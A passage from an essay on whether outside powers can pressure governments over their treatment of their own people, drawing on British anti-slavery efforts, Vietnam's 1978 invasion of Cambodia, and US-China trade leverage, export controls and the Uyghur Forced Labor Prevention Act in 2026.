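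Those episodes show that the method would not work on a self-sufficient power with secure weapons. It did not work on the United States or France, which were neither self-sufficient nor able to destroy Britain. They only had to be strong enough to make a quarrel damaging to Britain.

A true hegemon would not have to back down to anyone. If its voters or rulers hated slavery, it could end slavery even in countries that Britain had to leave alone. But if the hegemon enslaved its own subjects, no outside power could free them.

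Britain was not a hegemon, but its record suggests how a hegemon could escape outside pressure over its treatment of its own subjects. While it kept about thirty ships off West Africa to suppress the slave trade, roughly a million people died in the Irish famine under a government run from London. Foreigners sent food and money, but no foreign power forced Britain to provide more relief. In 1865, after an uprising at Morant Bay in Jamaica, troops and militia under the British governor killed more than 400 people. The pressure to hold him responsible came from campaigners in Britain. He lost his job, but no court convicted him.

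A hegemon's efforts to help people elsewhere would therefore depend on its own politics. The Dissenters had influence because politicians needed their votes. A government that no longer needed votes because of AI could still oppose cruelty abroad if its rulers chose to, but a determined minority could no longer make it do so. Kaufmann and Pape also warn that future moral campaigns may be unwelcome to outsiders. The Dissenters themselves wanted to turn freed Africans into pious Christians and docile workers. A hegemon run by zealots could impose its religion on some countries even as it ended forced labour in others.

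### Vietnam's overthrow of the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, captured Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975. They emptied the cities and forced people to work in the countryside. They executed officials of the old government, educated people, members of ethnic minorities and eventually many of their own comrades. In less than four years, between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people died from execution, starvation, overwork and disease.

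Vietnam went to war because the Khmer Rouge claimed Vietnamese territory and kept attacking across the border, not because of those deaths. Its leaders had publicly treated the Khmer Rouge as fellow revolutionaries during the first two years of the killing. Major Khmer Rouge raids in 1977 killed hundreds of villagers, and Vietnam responded with a short invasion at the end of the year. It then withdrew and proposed that both armies pull back from the border under international supervision. The Khmer Rouge refused. In April 1978 their soldiers killed more than 3,000 civilians in and around the Vietnamese village of Ba Chuc.

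Vietnam also feared China, which supplied the Khmer Rouge with weapons and could threaten Vietnam from the north. In November 1978 Vietnam signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union for protection. On 25 December it invaded Cambodia with about 150,000 soldiers and a smaller force of Cambodian exiles. The army took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979, and Pol Pot fled towards the Thai border.

Most of the killing stopped because the people doing it had lost control of the country. Cambodians still faced hunger in 1979, a civil war, and ten years of occupation under a one-party government that Vietnam had installed. This was not freedom, but the new government did not try to kill a large part of the population. Vietnam saved a great many Cambodians while defending its own border. Kaufmann and Pape say that no one did anything to save Cambodia, which is fair only as a description of what governments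 were trying to do.

Without the Vietnamese invasion, many more people would probably have died, even if the Khmer Rouge had lost power a year or two later. They might have fallen without it, since purges had wrecked their forces in the east and some of their soldiers there had rebelled in 1978. But Pol Pot had crushed the rebellion and still controlled the government when the Vietnamese arrived.

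Other countries punished Vietnam heavily for invading Cambodia. China invaded northern Vietnam in February 1979 and fought there for about a month. Japan and several Western countries cut off aid, and the United States kept up its trade embargo. In the UN General Assembly that September, 71 countries voted to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat and 35 voted against. China sent weapons through Thailand to the remaining Khmer Rouge, who kept fighting throughout the occupation. Vietnam withdrew its troops in 1989.

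Some governments defended this on principle. France's representative told the Security Council that it would be extremely dangerous to let states overthrow a foreign government because it was detestable. Small countries with strong neighbours had good reason to agree. But Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda in the same year and met very little punishment. The main difference was that Vietnam was a Soviet ally, so China and the United States wanted to weaken it, even though it had removed one of the worst governments of the century.

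The Khmer Rouge came closer than most governments to self-sufficiency. They abolished money, closed the borders and preached self-reliance, so threatening to stop trade would have achieved little. Foreign opinion mattered to them even less. They depended on Chinese weapons and advisers, but China does not seem to have used that influence to save anyone. Vietnam's much stronger army eventually drove them from power.

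A self-sufficient power with secure nuclear weapons could deter that army too. Without the border attacks, Vietnam might never have invaded. A cruel government that did not attack its neighbours would give them less reason to remove it.

Pol Pot's cruelty also made his government easier to defeat. He starved the people who fed his soldiers and killed many of his own commanders. Other commanders escaped to Vietnam, including Heng Samrin, who became the head of the new government. A ruler with an army of machines could murder his officers without weakening it, and an invader would have far fewer defectors to help replace him.

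## What the United States and China use their trade leverage for in 2026

The United States and China have a great deal of foreign trade to lose, unlike the Khmer Rouge, which had almost none. In 2026 neither can do without the other's supplies. They are also the two leading AI powers, so their dealings give some idea of what such powers ask for while trade still gives them leverage over each other.

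### What each side can withhold

China needs advanced chips and the machines that make them. American companies design the best AI chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan with ASML's machines, so Washington's control depends partly on foreign factories. To extend that control, Washington claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the Commerce Department widened that authority in December 2024. The department also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.

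The United States needs rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and robots. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. When China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, some foreign carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks and had to stop production lines.

Both governments restrict exports of production technology as well as products. Washington restricts chipmaking machines, and Beijing restricts the equipment and know-how for processing rare earths. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit, China will address American concerns about shortages of the minerals and about its limits on selling the processing technology. A country with this technology could eventually stop buying the minerals from China, so Washington was in effect asking Beijing to give up some of its leverage.

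China's threat works faster, because a factory that runs out of magnets stops, while a data centre that can't buy new chips keeps running its old ones. America's threat may last longer, because other countries have rare earth deposits and could probably build refineries within several years, but ASML needed decades to develop its best chipmaking machines.

The United States and China are each spending public money to end their dependence on the other. In May 2024 China set up a state fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its chip industry. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price.

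The State Department also launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The early signatories of its declaration included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India in February. The declaration is a statement of intent and doesn't oblige members to share supplies in a shortage or to join in cutting off an outsider.

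Pax Silica is far from being a bloc. In November 2026 Washington began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, one of its own partners, because it thought too many might end up in China. Membership also doesn't depend on how governments treat their people, since the members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies that ban political parties.

### Three summits and a truce

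The present trade truce dates from a 2025 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in South Korea. Each side had used its control of scarce goods largely to get the other to relax its own controls. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal lists Chinese promises to effectively eliminate controls on rare earths, stop retaliating against American chip companies and halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported that Washington delayed a rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until November 2026.

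In Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, on top of earlier soybean commitments. The American account of the meeting does not mention Taiwan. The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* notes that Trump had called a possible weapons sale to Taiwan a "negotiating chip". If he traded away Taiwan's defences, American leverage could help Beijing bring more people under its rule.

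In Washington in September, the United States and China backed lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) lists fish, logs and medical devices on one side and toys and children's car seats on the other. The two governments also extended their trade truce to January 10, 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they promised faster work on military crisis communications.

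The September summit also produced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), so the talks aren't limited to systems far beyond human ability. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has said which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

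Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. A working channel might prevent a war that neither side wanted, but, like MAIM, it would do nothing about repression at home.

The third summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, achieved little. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. A former Chinese foreign ministry official said Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to hold back if Washington gets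 tougher.

The year's main demands fall into four groups, though rare earths could go under security as well as trade:

| Subject | Washington wanted | Beijing wanted | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A common line on Iran and North Korea; a channel for AI incidents | Restraint over Taiwan; fewer chip controls | Agreement on Iran and the channel; tighter chip controls |
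| Market access | Rare earths; sales of aircraft and farm goods | Lower tariffs; a longer truce | Truce extended; Chinese deliveries behind schedule |
| Detained nationals | Freedom for two Americans | No reported demand | Both still in custody |
| Treatment of the other's own people | Freedom for a few named prisoners | No outside interference | One well-known prisoner freed |

### What Trump asked for on behalf of Chinese citizens

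The White House's *President Donald J. Trump's Visit to China* (2017) recorded "a frank exchange of views on human rights issues." The White House account of the May 2026 summit records no such exchange. Prokerala's *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (2026), which relays an article from The Diplomat, reports that the Chinese statement did not mention human rights either.

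Just before the September summit, Human Rights Watch's *Responding to Xi and Trump's Illiberal World Order* (2026) predicted that human rights would almost certainly not be discussed. The same day, China's ambassador called democracy and human rights "red lines", according to The Straits Times' *Trump to raise US detainees with Xi*. The detailed summaries of the American fact sheet in The Korea Times and The Tribune don't mention human rights.

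Trump did raise China's treatment of its own people with Xi. In May he asked Xi to free Ezra Jin, the pastor of an unregistered church, and Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong newspaper owner and democracy campaigner. Angelus News' *China frees Christian pastor Ezra Jin Mingri* (2026) reports that Trump later called the case of Lai, who is serving 20 years, a "tough one". But Jin reached Los Angeles on July 4. Chinese officials had told him that his release resulted from the two leaders' talks and was a goodwill gesture for American Independence Day, according to a statement by the Christian group ChinaAid in The Straits Times' *China frees jailed pastor Ezra Jin* (2026).

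Trump says he brought up such cases again in September, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he discussed release of political prisoners with Xi*. If he did, Human Rights Watch's prediction was slightly too pessimistic.

Jin's release is good evidence that a request from a powerful foreign leader can help a named prisoner. It did much less for other worshippers. CNA's *Pastor freed from prison in China* (2026) reports that China still held eight members of his church. The authorities had also raided another unregistered church in June. Letting Jin leave pleased Trump and rid Beijing of a troublesome preacher. Ending mass detention in Xinjiang, by contrast, would mean giving up a policy that Beijing considers important to its control of the region.

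Days before the May summit, both houses of Congress urged Trump to press for the release of six named prisoners. One was Gulshan Abbas, a Uyghur woman whose sister campaigns for her in the United States. She was still in prison in late June. Nothing in the published record indicates that Trump asked Xi to change China's policies towards Uyghurs or Tibetans, though he could have done so in private.

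American leverage has not even freed American citizens held in China. Youlin Chen, an expert on North Korean nuclear tests, has been in a Chinese prison since late 2024, and Chinese authorities arrested Min Zin, a scholar from Myanmar, in June 2026. Chen's wife said Trump raised her husband's case in May, but nothing happened.

Rare earths help explain American caution, but presidents were reluctant to use trade in this way long before China could threaten a shortage of magnets. In 1993 President Clinton made China's normal trade status depend on progress in human rights. A year later he acknowledged that China had not made enough progress, but he renewed the status anyway and dropped the condition. China's economy was then less than a tenth the size of America's, but American companies badly wanted access to its market.

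### An import ban tied to repression

The United States has one trade law that penalises repression inside China. Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in December 2021, and its main provisions took effect in June 2022. Under the Act, customs must presume that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list. It must keep such goods out unless the importer proves otherwise with "clear and convincing" evidence.

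Mondaq's *New Compliance Tools* (2026) describes two ways an importer can contest a customs decision. If officers only suspect a link to Xinjiang or a listed company, the importer has 30 days to respond and can try to show that there is no link. If officers have established a link, they exclude the goods, and the importer has 180 days to protest. Missing information about a single supplier can defeat the importer's whole case, according to Mondaq's *CBP Just Rewrote The Forced Labor Rulebook* (2026). According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *U.S. Government Announces Largest Expansion Of The UFLPA Entity List In History* (2026), any traceable amount of a banned input can hold up an entire shipment.

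Unlike most American pressure on China, the Act specifies what would end it. Its import rules expire in December 2029, but Beijing could in principle get them lifted earlier if it ended mass internment, forced labour and other gross abuses of Uyghurs and similar groups in Xinjiang, and the president certified that it had done so.

Enforcement continued alongside the summits. The Trump administration added no companies to the forced-labor list until July 31, 2026, when it added 43, bringing the total to 187. The 43 included one of China's largest capacitor makers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026). The administration added three genomics companies in October, Newsroom America (2026) reported.

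The Department of Homeland Security, or DHS (2026), put the goods that customs had refused under the Act at nearly $1 billion, or about $250 million a year. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of the goods Americans buy from China. The effect on trade is larger, since many importers stopped buying from Xinjiang before customs could stop their shipments. Customs also detains much more than it refuses, roughly $4 billion in shipments over four years according to Kelley Drye. Mondaq's *The Impacts Of Forced Labor Prevention On U.S. Trade Policy* says that customs released about 35% of the shipments it had stopped by the end of 2025.

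Those figures measure enforcement at ports, not forced labour in Xinjiang. Companies can comply with the Act by sending only permitted goods to the United States and selling the rest elsewhere, and some solar manufacturers set up separate supply chains to do this. In January 2026 a group of United Nations human rights experts said that transfers of workers under Xinjiang's state labour programmes had reached new heights. Officials may inflate the totals, and not every transfer is forced, but an increase would be unlikely if the Act had changed Chinese policy. The Act may still have prevented a larger increase. It would probably have more influence if other big markets also blocked these goods, and a European Union ban on goods made with forced labour is due to apply from December 2027.

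Part of the Act's strength is that it doesn't depend on much concern for Uyghurs. Both American parties support it, and American manufacturers benefit when customs turns away cheap competing goods. When DHS announced the new listings, its secretary said that foreign companies using slave labour must not undercut American workers. These mixed motives make the penalty more certain, but they also mean that it targets competing products. The ban doesn't apply to camps that make nothing for export or to cameras outside mosques. Britain's patrols against slave ships had a similar limitation. If robots replaced the forced workers, Xinjiang's exports could pass customs even if its prisons stayed full.

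### How denying chips reduces later leverage

Washington puts far more effort into keeping its lead in AI. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting computers that contained them, often in Southeast Asia. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule against such rentals. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes it as the latest step to limit China's use of American chips for training its best AI models.

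Sellers now need a US licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if a data centre starts serving such customers. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that officials will review the data-centre applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

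The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, said its earlier controls were needed to keep China from buying or making advanced chips that are critical for military advantage. Treating people better would not get Beijing the chips, so the controls give it no incentive to do so. Washington has occasionally used export controls against repression more directly. In 2019 it blacklisted 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang, including the surveillance company Hikvision, which stayed in business with other suppliers.

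Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips, because Chinese manufacturers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Suppose that China can make 20% of the advanced chips it needs, and that a complete cut-off would cost it 80. If American companies keep selling, perhaps Chinese factories meet 40% of the need after ten years, and a cut-off would still cost 60. If sales stop now, perhaps they meet 80% by then, and the threat is worth only 20. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

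China's use of rare earths as leverage has also led a buyer to look for other suppliers. After China held up shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan financed a supplier in Australia and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. China's leverage over Japan weakened but did not end, so this kind of leverage can last for many years after it is first used.

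Defenders of the controls can reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published seven years before the broad American controls of October 2022, made domestic chips a priority. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. Given that reluctance, China probably wouldn't have stayed dependent for long even if Washington had sold it more chips.

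The defence is strongest for chipmaking machines. Withholding them slows China's progress towards making its own chips, whereas withholding finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers. The United States would therefore preserve the most leverage by selling chips but not the machines. But the chips would strengthen a rival's AI immediately, and Washington couldn't take them back. A government that wants to outgrow the rest of the world, or fears that its rival will, is unlikely to strengthen that rival now for the sake of future influence. Its refusal to sell chips harms Chinese prisoners only if somebody would have used that influence to help them.

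### After the dependence ends

The United States and China still need each other in 2026, so self-sufficiency can't explain why they ask for so little on behalf of each other's people. If AI made both countries self-sufficient, Chinese prisoners would lose the protection of US trade leverage, which Washington was already using sparingly for them. They might also lose any protection they now get from Beijing's fear of much heavier sanctions, an effect that would not appear in summit statements.

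A different American government might ask for more. Congress passed the Uyghur Act, and in November a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. A year is also too short to judge sanctions that may need decades to work. Trade leverage is especially hard to use between two rivals that can hurt each other badly, so their record is little evidence of how a strong AI power might treat a weak one, or of what a dozen countries could achieve together.

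The two dependencies might not end at the same time. If the United States built enough refineries while China still needed foreign chipmaking machines, Washington could press Beijing over Xinjiang with much less fear of retaliation. American leverage over Chinese repression might be greatest in those years, then shrink as China learned to make the machines. But Washington would also want many other things from Beijing, including limits on China's AI.
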